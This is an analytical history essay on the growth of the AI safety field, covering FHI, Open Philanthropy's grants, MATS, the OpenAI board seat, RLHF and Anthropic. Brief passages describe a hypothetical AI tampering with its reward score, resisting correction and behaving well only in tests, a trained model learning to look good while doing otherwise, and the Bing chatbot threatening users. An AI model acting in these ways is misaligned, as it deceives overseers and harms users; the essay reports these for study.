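Much of FHI's work played no visible part in what followed ChatGPT, including its research on human enhancement, copying brains into computers, and why nobody has found extraterrestrials. Even the AI described in *Superintelligence* was unlike a chatbot. FHI's Eric Drexler came closer in 2019, when he argued that companies would be more likely to build a collection of AI services than a single agent with its own goals, though they have since put great effort into building agents too.

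The work on governance was probably more useful, because ministers alarmed about AI in 2023 needed advice from people who had already spent five years on the problem, and films could not have supplied them. FHI had started a programme on AI governance in 2017, under the political scientist Allan Dafoe, and published a research agenda for the subject the following year. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, helped write its 2018 report on malicious uses of AI. The programme grew into FHI's largest team and left Oxford in 2021 to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI.

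Working through academia also helped FHI reach other academics. Russell gave the keynote at the 2013 Oxford conference on the philosophy of AI, and later wrote a book that influenced Bengio. It is unclear how far FHI shaped Russell's own views, but a professor could accept an invitation to an Oxford conference much more easily than one from a group of bloggers.

Sandberg writes that events have "vindicated to some extent" FHI's early interest in radical forms of AI, which is a modest claim about its forecast. He is more careful about credit than many of FHI's admirers. He says that outside associates did most of the work of building many of these fields, and that FHI's part was often to give them a stable place to meet.

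### The closure

Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) on 16 April 2024, when public interest in its subject was higher than ever. In its farewell statement, the institute pointed out that leading AI companies and government agencies were now pursuing topics that had once struggled to survive "at the margins of a single philosophy department".

In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed FHI, stopped it from raising money or hiring, and in late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. FHI's staff blamed bureaucracy. One administrator invented a unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to the 308 emails he had to read and write to get one small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. This is the staff's side of the story, and Sandberg warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete. He also puts some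 of the blame on FHI, writing that it put too little effort into university politics and several times misjudged how other parts of the university would receive its messages.

FHI's closure counts against the way it handled its hosts, but it is much weaker evidence against its research or its decision to go to Oxford. Failure during a boom is stronger evidence than success when a group is free to grow, but FHI was not allowed to hire or raise money, so it could not benefit from the boom. A large part of the £13.3 million from Open Philanthropy was never spent. The governance team, which had left in time, flourished, and the junior researchers who left took their training elsewhere.

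Oxford's formality made FHI's strange subject respectable, but the university's rules later made the fast-moving institute unmanageable. Someone judging Bostrom's choice of Oxford by the health of his institute would have called it doubtful in 2008, brilliant in 2019 and a failure in 2024. If the aim was to move AI risk from the margins into universities, governments and companies, the better test is how much sooner it got there because FHI existed. FHI could pass that test even though it closed.

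## Open Philanthropy's field-building from 2015

Open Philanthropy awarded FHI £13.3 million in 2018 as part of a larger plan to get many more people working on the dangers of advanced AI, especially people trained in computer science. Its staff published their reasons before they spent most of the money, so readers can judge the decision by what the staff knew at the time.

### A small field with one large donor

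Open Philanthropy's 2015 review, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, lists who was already working on the problem. MIRI had taken in $1.24 million in 2014, and FHI had an annual budget of about £700,000. Musk's $10 million for the Future of Life Institute was several times those two amounts combined. When the institute invited proposals, about 300 applicants requested a total of nearly $100 million.

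Open Philanthropy helped pay for that grant programme, but most of the money came from Musk. Berger's claim that his organisation "jumpstarted" the field from 2015 leaves out Musk's larger contribution. The claim fits the next few years better, because Musk then turned his attention to OpenAI.

The review included an argument that sceptics would later make about credit. According to this argument, the largest risks were probably decades away, so other people might do the most important work once the danger was closer and easier to understand, making early efforts redundant or at least inefficient. Open Philanthropy's staff answered that powerful AI might arrive sooner, and that a mature research field could take years to build. They had also looked for arguments that the risks were not worth preparing for and found most of them unconvincing, partly because many critics attacked the idea of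 conscious, resentful machines instead of Bostrom's worry about machines that pursue a badly chosen goal too well.

### One chance in ten

In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), an essay with the same title as the review, Karnofsky explained why Open Philanthropy was making AI a major priority. He applied the three tests it used for every cause: importance (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how little others are doing) and tractability (whether more money and effort would help).

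The case for importance rested on Karnofsky's forecast of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. He was highly confident that the chance was at least 1%. By transformative AI he meant AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. One of his more specific tests was whether AI could do, at a similar cost, the work that accounted for most full-time jobs in 2016.

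In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky explained where the 10% came from. Müller and Bostrom's poll of leading researchers implied a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2024 or 2034, depending on the averaging method. He gave this little weight because he thought the respondents had answered off the cuff. He relied more on three researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. With three others, they listed the kinds of reasoning that AI still lacked and discussed how researchers might supply each one. The list wasn't obviously long, and nothing on it clearly required decades of trial and error. Their combined estimates supported a figure of at least 10%.

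Karnofsky wrote that a longer and more varied list could have led him to a much lower figure. To show that he did not assign a 10% probability lightly, he put the chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years at 5% or less.

The case that the field was neglected was simpler. Musk was now busy with OpenAI, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on that scale. Its few organisations also had little contact with mainstream AI researchers.

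He had long doubted that the problem was tractable, mainly because work on a technology that might be a century away could easily be futile. He changed his mind partly because of the 10%, and partly because researchers had shown him problems they could already study. For example, programmers often train an AI system by giving it a numerical reward, such as the score in a video game. A more capable system might discover that it could tamper with whatever records the score, and then resist anyone who tried to undo the tampering. It might also behave perfectly in tests because it had not yet discovered how to tamper with the score.

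Much of Karnofsky's aim was to increase the number of capable people thinking about the risks, which he expected to be useful even if the research he funded on these problems was not. Open Philanthropy's strategy could therefore succeed even if nobody yet knew which research approach was right, whereas MIRI had bet mostly on one approach.

### What success was supposed to look like

Daniel Dewey, who ran the AI programme, described the goal in a talk, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017). He asked his audience to imagine two worlds. In one, transformative AI comes as a surprise and hardly anyone has made a career of thinking about it. In the other, professional fields have existed for years, with experts who know and criticise each other's work. He thought a good outcome was much more likely in the second.

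Dewey proposed tracking the growth of these fields because nobody could compare how the future would go with and without a particular grant. He admitted that growth might be the wrong goal, but it could be measured. He also restated Karnofsky's forecast as a more than 10% chance by 2036, so that the date would not move a year later every year.

Dewey was more confident about technical research than about policy. Universities already had people with the right skills for the technical work, and a funder could support professors, their students and their workshops. The largest academic grants went to Russell's group at Berkeley and Bengio's in Montreal, and Dewey hoped to add fellowships for doctoral students. Open Philanthropy had also made an unusual grant to OpenAI. But Dewey said he and his colleagues were not sure how to build a field around how governments and companies should handle powerful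 AI.

### A sound bet on evidence few could check

On this record, the decision was good. Open Philanthropy began by committing mostly senior staff time rather than large sums, and planned to review that commitment after about a year. Karnofsky listed ways he might be wrong, including that AI companies and researchers might do everything necessary without him. He wrote that the cause would have been worth working on even with a negligible chance of transformative AI within 20 years, though as a lower priority. A critic who rejects the 10% estimate can therefore argue that Open Philanthropy committed too much, but has a much weaker case that it should have stayed out.

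The weak point is that outsiders could see little of the evidence. The 10% figure came largely from private conversations and an unpublished document, and Karnofsky said he didn't expect to convince readers. His three main advisers were close friends, early in their careers, who worked on AI and might have been too excited about it. He acknowledged the danger of an "echo chamber" and tried to avoid it by asking to talk with 35 researchers he knew less well. 25 agreed, and he met fewer strong sceptics than he had expected. But a few prominent researchers who seemed likely to be sceptical declined, so the conversations probably made the idea look less controversial than it was.

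Dewey's measure of success was also flawed, because a funder can make a field grow by paying people to join it, whether or not their work makes AI safer. None of these documents estimates how many people would have entered the field without Open Philanthropy, which is the number most needed to judge how much credit it deserves.

### From five fellows to cohorts of a hundred

Berger's favourite example of an early grant to a project that later grew is ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), which trains AI safety researchers. It began as a side project of students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, who wanted a summer programme for software engineers. Open Philanthropy gave them $250,000 in 2019. The first cohort had five fellows, and the programme had no permanent full-time staff at the time.

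According to Coefficient Giving, MATS now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 scholars, and accepts between 4% and 7% of applicants. It reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security, many of them at large AI companies and government institutes. Berger discloses that his wife joined its staff in December 2025.

The 80% figure measures where alumni went, but not how much MATS influenced that. A programme that accepts one applicant in 20 can choose people who were already determined to enter the field. If 60 of every 100 scholars would have found such work anyway, MATS added 20 people rather than 80. A fair test would be to count how many of the applicants who narrowly missed a place work in AI safety today.

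Berger also picked MATS as an example because it succeeded, so its success is weak evidence about the average grant. Since MATS looked unpromising at first, its success is a good reason to make many small grants to unproven groups, but Open Philanthropy cannot claim to have foreseen it.

The largest sums came much later. Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants. Its separate team for recruiting and training people gave away more than $150 million in 2025, mostly for AI. Berger says technical grants rose because better AI systems had made safety experiments more practical, and because the work now lacked money and people more than ideas. Progress in AI therefore gave the funder better projects to support, as well as making the early grants look wise.

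### The field before and after ChatGPT

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates the size of the field by listing organisations and guessing the number of full-time workers at each from staff pages, LinkedIn and published research. It includes the totals from the same analyst's 2022 count, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*. A separate automated count classified papers accepted at machine learning conferences as about safety or not.

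| | Up to 2022 | Since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time technical workers | 300 (2022) | 600 (2025) |
| Full-time workers in policy, advocacy and similar | 100 (2022) | 500 (2025) |
| Technical groups founded | 39, of which 23 in 2021–2022 | 30 (2023–2025) |
| Safety papers at machine learning conferences | 9 (2019), 48 (2022) | 101 (2023), 370 (2024) |
| Safety papers as a share of all papers accepted | 0.3% (2019), 1.0% (2022) | 1.5% (2023), 4.2% (2024) |

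Technical research was already growing fast before ChatGPT. About 11 new groups appeared each year in 2021 and 2022, and about 10 each year afterwards. Readers of the earlier count noted that new alignment preprints and forum posts had risen from fewer than 20 in 2017 to more than 400 in 2022, though forum posts made up most of the increase.

The number of workers before 2022 is harder to estimate. The analysis finds that the technical workforce has grown by 21% a year since 2010, but it assumes that every organisation has always had as many safety staff as it has today. It therefore counts 30 at DeepMind in 2010, the year it was founded. A reader who was around in 2015 objected that the resulting estimate of about 50 people in 2015 was too high, and guessed 30 at most. The analyst agreed that 50 was too high. If the reader is right, the technical field grew by about 39% a year between 2015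 and 2022 and by about 26% a year from then until 2025.

Policy work followed a different path, growing fivefold in three years. Of the 45 organisations on the list, 20 date from 2023 or later. These newer organisations include the British and American government institutes for AI safety and the European AI Office, which together employ 85 of the people in the policy count. Dewey had not known how to build this field in 2017, and governments did much of the building themselves after ChatGPT alarmed them.

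All these totals are rough. Another reader pointed out that the analyst's estimates for past years keep rising as overlooked groups are discovered, and suggested today's figure might be too low by half or more. Some of the apparent growth since 2022 may come from more thorough counting.

Open Philanthropy accounts for only part of the field's growth before ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-3, an impressive earlier language model, in 2020, and specialists noticed it long before the public did. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried also put large sums into the field, shortly before his fraud came to light.

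### What people remember

Open Philanthropy has tried to measure its influence by asking people how they came to their work. In late 2020 it invited 242 people to complete a long survey, and paid $200 to each of the 217 who did. Its staff and advisers chose people who seemed likely to do unusually valuable longtermist work, which is intended to improve the very long-run future and includes AI safety, biosecurity and other causes. *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) reports that 39% had or were studying for a doctorate and 61% had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities.

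Respondents divided credit among 34 organisations, writings and groups, giving 60–70% to organisations, 20–30% to writings, and 10–20% to local groups and discussion sites. When another question also let them credit individuals they had talked to, individuals received about 30% and organisations' share fell to about 40%. The influences that did best on every measure included the careers charity 80,000 Hours, student and local effective altruism groups, FHI, and the writings of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Rose thinks most of these influences took effect between 2015 and 2018, so ChatGPT cannot explain them.

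In 2023 Open Philanthropy ran a similar survey and asked 329 people to name the four most important influences on their careers, without giving them a list. About 60% named at least one programme or organisation that its recruiting and training team was funding. University groups came first with 25%, followed by 80,000 Hours with 20% and effective altruism conferences with 12%. Yudkowsky's writing, which reached its readers without a grant programme, got 11%. Only six people named MATS, which was still young.

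These surveys are good evidence that the programmes reached the people who later did the work, but much weaker evidence that the programmes were necessary. Rose warns that the 2020 data consist mainly of success stories and contain very little about people who started on this path and then left. Students whom the movement put off for good would not have been invited to respond. The respondents also knew that a major funder of their field was asking the questions.

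Even people who remember honestly and accurately cannot know what would have happened otherwise. One recipient of an Open Philanthropy career grant said that they would probably have ended up in AI governance anyway, but that the support had made them useful much sooner. The founder of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, received a copy of *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. He began safety research in 2022 with a grant from another fund, went through MATS in early 2023, and then started Apollo. FHI, the other fund and MATS could each truthfully claim him as a success.

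### The same field, three years later

The person with the career grant was describing time gained, and simple arithmetic gives an idea of how much that time could matter. Suppose a field of N people has grown at a steady yearly rate g. If it had started d years later, it would have N/(1 + g)^d people today.

The technical field had about 300 people in 2022. If it grew 21% a year, a three-year delay would have left it with 300/1.21³, or 169 people. A one-year delay would have left 248, and a five-year delay 116. The same delay shrinks the field more when growth is faster. At 39% a year, a three-year delay would have left 112.

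The late field would also have done less work. By the end of 2022, it would have done only as much as the real field had done by the end of 2019, so it would have fallen short by the amount of work the real field did in 2020, 2021 and 2022. At 21% growth, that is 205 + 248 + 300, or 753 person-years.

What would have happened next depends on why people joined after ChatGPT. The table shows the field's size under the three-year delay, up to 2025, when the actual field had about 600 people.

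| Why people joined after 2022 | Size in 2025 after the delay | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Existing researchers recruited and trained them, so the late field doubles as the real one did | 339 | 261 |
| ChatGPT attracted them, so the same 300 people join | 469 | 131 |
| ChatGPT attracted them, and would also have attracted everyone missing because of the delay | 600 | 0 |

Berger's phrase "early bets compound" describes the first row, where the late field falls further and further behind. In the third row, the early work has no effect on the size of the field by 2025, but it still has value. If the gap closed steadily over the three years, the field would have lost about 130 more person-years to the delay, for a total of almost 900.

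MATS's admission rate is evidence against the third row. The programme turns away more than nine applicants in ten, so the field has enough interested people and is more likely short of places and of experienced researchers to supervise them. A field that had started later would have had fewer of both. The growth in conference papers supports the third row. Their number rose almost eightfold between 2022 and 2024, much faster than programmes like MATS could have trained the researchers. Many of those researchers must have moved from other parts of machine learning, although some may only have started describing similar work as safety research.

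The true figure for 2025 probably lies between the second and third rows, a shortfall of up to about 130 of 600 technical researchers. The early money made a larger difference in 2022 and 2023, when companies and governments suddenly wanted people who already knew the subject.

All of this assumes the three-year delay, and nobody knows the true figure. Dewey reported in 2017 that few other funders had entered the field in the previous year, although he had thought it quite possible that many would. Bankman-Fried's fund made its grants in 2022. A three-year delay therefore seems reasonable, but Musk or another rich donor could have shortened it by giving more.

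### Two accounts of the same money

The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt also thinks that Open Philanthropy built the field, and that it did great harm. At the end of 2023, she argued in Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic* that effective altruist organisations had spent half a billion dollars on existential risk from AI since 2014, most of it from Open Philanthropy. In her view, the money built a "well-oiled 'x-risk' machine" that took over news coverage and regulation in 2023. Her later article, *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, returned to Open Philanthropy's 2016 decision to make AI safety a priority.

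In November 2025, President Trump's adviser David Sacks cited her research when he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" backed by $1 billion (Fortune, 2025).

Weiss-Blatt is right that the money helped to shape the debate. Open Philanthropy supplied over 90% of the funding for the Center for AI Safety, which organised the May 2023 statement on extinction risk. The scientists who signed might have been just as worried without the group, but someone else would have had to draft a statement and collect their signatures.

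Her own chronology suggests that money was not enough. The funding began in 2014, but the panic she describes began in 2023. She recounts that the first news stories about ChatGPT were about students cheating, and that stories about AI-generated images were about copyright. The turning point came in February 2023, when Microsoft's new Bing chatbot tried to break up a *New York Times* columnist's marriage, and his article became one of the most widely read in the newspaper's history. Open Philanthropy had funded neither the chatbot nor the article. The Future of Life Institute, nearly 90% of whose money she traces to Musk, released the first open letter of that year, which called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

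Half a billion dollars is also less than it sounds in this industry. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that Google had paid the same amount for DeepMind alone.

Berger and Weiss-Blatt disagree about whether the field is a good thing, but both accounts depend on the money having been decisive. If alarming AI systems would have produced a similar field by 2025 without it, Berger's organisation deserves less praise, and less blame from Weiss-Blatt.

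She also quotes an objection from the psychologist Steven Pinker that does not depend on causation in this way. Pinker calculated that half a billion dollars spent on preventing malaria could have saved 100,000 lives, or one for every $5,000. This is a fair challenge to the decision itself, because it concerns what else the money could have bought. The comparison is realistic, since Berger credits his organisation's global health grants with saving more than 100,000 lives. Karnofsky had argued in 2016 that the stakes were large enough to outweigh a 90% chance that transformative AI would not arrive within 20 years. But he gave no figure to compare with $5,000 a life, so anyone who doubted that existential risk was real had little reason to prefer his choice to Pinker's.

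In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) offer a fuller explanation than money alone. They study how the field produces knowledge and recruits people by examining its online forums, careers advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They argue that these activities reinforce one another and have merged several overlapping groups into a single community with shared values and methods. Their opening example is an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models and keeps up with safety research through the community's forums. University groups came top in the 2023 survey, which suggests that this path is typical.

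According to Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, their study appeared in a journal issue critical of the AI industry's power over research. The study also doesn't estimate how many people would have joined the field without the grants, but it supports Karnofsky's worry about an echo chamber. If the same community trains researchers, publishes forecasts and judges prizes, its members may mistake agreement among themselves for independent confirmation. Open Philanthropy wanted a field whose experts criticised one another, but one that grows mainly through its own student groups and forums may produce less of that criticism than its size suggests.

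Ahmed and colleagues also credit Bankman-Fried's fund with helping to push the community's ideas into the mainstream in 2022. The fund dissolved when his company collapsed that November, the same month ChatGPT appeared, but the community kept growing. This shows that the field could survive losing one very rich donor. It doesn't show that the field could have grown without any, because Open Philanthropy was still funding much of it.

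## Early support for the AI companies

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy made its largest early grant for AI safety, $30 million, to OpenAI, which was building advanced AI. According to *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017), this was more than it had given to all its other AI safety grantees combined. People worried about AI had earlier helped DeepMind find its first investor, and in 2021 some of them founded Anthropic. Some members of the field therefore helped bring about the progress behind ChatGPT, so that progress was not pure luck for the field.

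### DeepMind's first investor

Shane Legg already knew Yudkowsky's circle when he, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. *Book Review*, a blogger's account of Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company, describes how Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected superhuman AI, and introduced him to Yudkowsky there. Yudkowsky then introduced both men to Thiel, the main donor to his institute, according to Campos and Schiff.

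Business Insider, citing the *New York Times*, reports that Hassabis prepared for a year to meet Thiel, who he knew loved chess. At a party in Thiel's house, Hassabis talked about the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, though players count them as equal in value. Thiel agreed to see the founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million.

Demis Hassabis prepared for a year to meet Peter Thiel, so he would probably have found another way to reach him. Thiel's money was harder to replace, because in 2010 a company that meant to build general AI was an eccentric investment. Thiel liked it partly for that reason, according to the LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's history. Without him, DeepMind might have started later or stayed smaller.

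Other investors soon followed. LittleSis, a database of powerful people's connections, lists Musk, the entrepreneur Scott Banister, the venture firm Horizons Ventures and Jaan Tallinn among DeepMind's owners. Tallinn, who helped create Skype and became a major donor to safety groups, invested only in the second and third funding rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. By late 2012 Thiel was unwilling to invest more because he found DeepMind too expensive and, surprisingly for that date, too mainstream. Musk then boasted about his stake to Google's co-founder Larry Page, which drew Google's attention. Google bought the company in January 2014, although Facebook had offered more. By then the community's help was no longer decisive, though it could have been in 2010.

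### The quarrel behind OpenAI

Hassabis wanted the best AI researchers to work on a single team, like the physicists of the Manhattan Project, so that nobody would have to race. When he sold DeepMind, he bargained for a committee to oversee its ethics and safety, and he invited Musk to join. The committee met at Musk's company SpaceX. In 2015 Musk helped found OpenAI as a rival. The LessWrong *Book review* quotes Mallaby on Hassabis's anger that Musk had heard DeepMind's plans at the meeting and then used them against the company.

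Musk feared AI. He had recommended *Superintelligence* the year before OpenAI was founded, and he reacted badly when Page told him that worrying about machines replacing people was "speciesist". But he had also tried to buy DeepMind, and Mallaby portrays him as bitter about losing it to Google. Fear of AI shaped OpenAI's stated mission and attracted researchers who were also afraid. Nobody can say whether Musk would have paid for a competitor to Google out of rivalry alone.

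### What $30 million bought

OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy to fund safety research. Open Philanthropy replied with a bigger proposal, under which it would give OpenAI $10 million a year for three years to spend as it liked, and Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board. He and one other director would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, early study of policy problems, and careful basic research.

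Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI rather than from how OpenAI used the money. Its staff thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any group that only studied the risks. That was a good forecast. The staff had at first disagreed with OpenAI's plan to distribute AI as widely as possible, because keeping some breakthroughs secret might be safer, but by 2017 they knew of no clear disagreement.

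Open Philanthropy's published reasons for its grant to OpenAI did not discuss whether the money might speed up AI, a strange omission for a funder whose main worry was that AI might arrive before anyone had made it safe. The page also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, two OpenAI researchers who advised Open Philanthropy, lived in the same house as Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Dario Amodei was also one of the three advisers behind Karnofsky's 10% forecast. Outsiders had good reason to want a second opinion on the grant, though none of this shows that it was a mistake.

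Within weeks of the grant, *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* argued that OpenAI did not much need the money and that its real gain was the public approval of the largest funder in AI safety.

The grant can't have created OpenAI, which had opened more than a year earlier. In the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a commenter who had reread messages from the time and talked to Karnofsky guessed that without the grant OpenAI would have had to raise money before 2019, or its original backers would have given more. Another commenter thought the extra money could have mattered, comparing frontier research to drawing balls from an urn. If each experiment costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a model impressive enough to attract large investors, the grant would pay for 30 experiments, with a 26% chance of at least one success. But if OpenAI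 could already pay for 100 experiments, 30 more would raise its chance only from 63% to 73%. If it could draw on everything its founders had pledged, up to $1 billion, 30 more would add almost nothing to its chance.

The first commenter, who had sat on the board of another AI laboratory, rejected the comparison with an urn. In their experience, a good story and smaller signs of progress along the way had kept investors paying. Whichever view is right, the $30 million probably changed OpenAI's pace very little.

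The board seat's effect is harder to establish. The first commenter wrote that Karnofsky had kept safety on the agenda and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on it, but admitted that influence on a board is difficult to prove. *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism* also counts OpenAI's 2023 promise of 20% of its resources for aligning future superintelligence as a success of the movement. The promise covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had at the time. If OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year, as the computation used in training had, the promised amount would be less than a thousandth of its total in 2027.

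The seat later passed to Helen Toner, a researcher with ties to effective altruism. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman as chief executive, and he was back within days. The dismissal was the largest decision in which the influence Open Philanthropy had bought at OpenAI counted. In 2017 Open Philanthropy had set itself the test of whether its involvement was tangibly making OpenAI a force for safety, and by that test the result was bad. Still, buying that influence was not obviously foolish, because the price was low for a funder of its size and outsiders had few other ways to influence a leading AI laboratory.

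### Training a model on people's opinions

Safety researchers also supplied a method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. A language model first learns to continue text, so it may respond to a question by writing more questions. To make it helpful, a company has it write several answers to the same request, and people pick the ones they prefer. The company then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores *a* and *b*, the usual formula puts the chance that a person prefers A at 1/(1 + e^(*b* − *a*)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Finally, the company trains the first model on new requests, adjusting it towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

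Christiano first wrote about the idea in 2015 and began working on it full-time at OpenAI in 2017. He considered using simulated ratings, but Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him that ratings from real people would be more convincing. The first raters were volunteers Christiano found among rationalists and effective altruists, according to *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism*. A trial with language models that year had disappointing results, and OpenAI finished its first full project of the kind in 2019. Colleagues then applied the method to products. When Christiano left in early 2021, Jan Leike took over his team.

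He did all this for safety reasons. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI was to have people judge what it did and train it to do what they judged good. This would eventually fail, because people can only reward what looks good to them, and a capable system might learn to look good while doing something else. But most machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought human judgments were too expensive to train on, so they took no interest in how the method might fail later. He wanted to get the basic version working so that people could study its weaknesses and build better methods, such as having two AI systems argue while a person judges the debate.

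### How much ChatGPT owed to it

*In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism* lists RLHF first among the movement's achievements in AI and describes it as "widely considered the key breakthrough behind ChatGPT". Christiano would gain most from this description, but he disputed it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, written soon after ChatGPT's release, arguing that other methods worked nearly as well.

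OpenAI had nearly run the relevant experiment. It trained one model, text-davinci-002, to imitate good examples, including answers that people had rated highly. It trained the next, text-davinci-003, with RLHF, and released it a few days before ChatGPT. Christiano had seen comparisons suggesting that the newer model was better, but only modestly. The comparison was imperfect because OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models. He gave more weight to OpenAI's decisions to train ChatGPT for conversation and make it easy for anyone to use. The public had also not noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3, so ChatGPT came as a large surprise. One reader who had used both models disagreed, and remembered finding ChatGPT much better at dialogue on its first day.

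Christiano's main critic in the discussion thought RLHF accounted for most of ChatGPT's success, and found further support for this view in February 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot began to insult and threaten its users. An outside observer guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and the critic concluded that a chatbot trained in the next best way was too unpleasant to sell. Others replied that Microsoft had trained it badly, since earlier models without RLHF had behaved better. The evidence from both sides best fits the suggestion that RLHF does little to improve a model's best answers but prevents many of its worst, which matters a great deal to a company with a reputation to protect.

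If the guess about Bing is right, the chatbot that alarmed people most that winter, when it urged a columnist to leave his wife, was trained without RLHF, the safety researchers' method. That would weaken the case for crediting RLHF with alerting the public to AI.

The critic then estimated that ChatGPT had added $10 billion to AI investment, out of a 2023 total he put at $200–500 billion. Christiano answered that an increase of 2–5% might bring powerful AI forward by a week or two. Their estimates of the release's overall effect remained further apart, because the critic expected the new money to go more directly into building the most powerful systems.

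| What may have sped AI up | Estimated speed-up | Whose estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's own work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | A few days | Christiano |
| The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | Christiano |
| The release of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks | His critic |
| Everyone with effective altruist or similar motives who worked at OpenAI | 6 months to 3 years | A defender of the Open Philanthropy grant |

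All of these are guesses, and Christiano called his first one a wild guess. He thought his work placed him among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not the top ten. The estimate in the bottom row covers far more people than the others, so it does not contradict them. It also comes from someone who approved of the grant and thought the effect on safety was worth the lost time.

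### Anthropic

That bottom row is large because people worried about AI did more at OpenAI than work on RLHF. Amodei helped to lead the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3. Jared Kaplan led the research showing how predictably language models improve with size, and Tom Brown was the first author of the GPT-3 paper. They hoped that a careful group in the lead would have time to make its models safe before anyone else caught up. Christiano thinks critics have a better case against this work than against RLHF. Amodei, Kaplan and Brown all left to found Anthropic.

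*In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism* names Dustin Moskovitz, Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried as Anthropic's original investors. Tallinn has since corrected the list, explaining that Bankman-Fried was not in the first round and bought $500 million of non-voting shares later, when Anthropic was already well established. Tallinn also says that the founders could have raised as much from ordinary venture capitalists, perhaps on better terms, but chose sympathetic investors because they did not want the profit motive to dominate their early strategy. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but he is probably right, because by 2021 investors were eager to back well-known AI researchers, and several other companies founded by former OpenAI staff did get venture capital.

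Early supporters' approval may have been harder to replace than their money. Tallinn concedes that having trusted investors might have helped Anthropic recruit, though he isn't sure. Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic partly because he did not want to signal approval of its plans. The 2017 critic had raised the same concern about OpenAI.

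Anthropic also unintentionally hastened the release of ChatGPT. It had built a similar chatbot in 2022 but had not released it. According to the LessWrong *Book review*, OpenAI heard a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release it, and hurried ChatGPT out first. In this way Anthropic, which was founded on caution, helped to start the race it had hoped to prevent.

### More credit, blame, or neither

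Admirers can give the community more credit for this, because it warned that powerful AI was coming and then helped to produce the event that convinced everyone else. Critics can use the same facts to blame the community, because it brought the danger closer and left less time to prepare. A sceptic of both views can answer that these companies, or others like them, would have appeared anyway.

The sceptic has a strong case that such systems would have existed anyway. Researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, while working on ordinary problems such as translation. Alec Radford at OpenAI then trained transformers on large amounts of text before giving them particular tasks, and this work had nothing to do with alignment either. Hinton's laboratory in Toronto had already shown in 2012 what neural networks could do with graphics chips. Google,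 Facebook and Microsoft all had the money to continue.

Google had the transformer, the computing power and the staff to build large language models, but its executives didn't invest heavily in them until after ChatGPT, even though GPT-3 had appeared in 2020 and Google's head of AI research had urged them to. DeepMind underestimated the value of making models larger in about 2019 and fell behind. For several years, the people most willing to bet on very large language models were at OpenAI, and many of them had gone there because they took the dangers of AI seriously. A fair guess is that without them, a product like ChatGPT would have arrived between several months and a few years later. Most of that difference comes from the people themselves and from OpenAI having existed for them to join, and little of it from safety donors' money.

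Mallaby leans towards thinking that a race was inevitable. The LessWrong reviewer disagrees, because the story depends so much on Musk's and Altman's personal motives, which other people in their place might not have shared. Both could be right if a grudge started a race in 2015 that would have begun by 2030 anyway.

In the critics' view, a delay matters only if somebody would have used the time well. Karnofsky has said that faster progress is bad, all else being equal, but that OpenAI was probably more interested in the risks than whichever company would have taken its place. The critics answer that a little extra interest in safety inside one company can't make up for everyone outside it losing a year. Forum users have tried to settle this by asking, for example, whether a 5% greater focus on alignment at OpenAI would justify speeding up the race by 0.1%. They could not agree, and nobody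 had measured either number.

### A world without the worriers

A 2025 essay about a "quiet timeline" is the most detailed attempt to describe what would have happened otherwise. In its imagined history, Yudkowsky never talks to Bostrom, Hassabis or Altman, Hinton and Russell never worry about AI, and nobody founds DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Neural networks still succeed at recognising images in 2012, but investment grows more slowly. Google, Microsoft and a few Chinese laboratories develop language models as a dull service for business customers. Nobody spends much on human feedback, so the models are blunt, and users learn to work around their faults.

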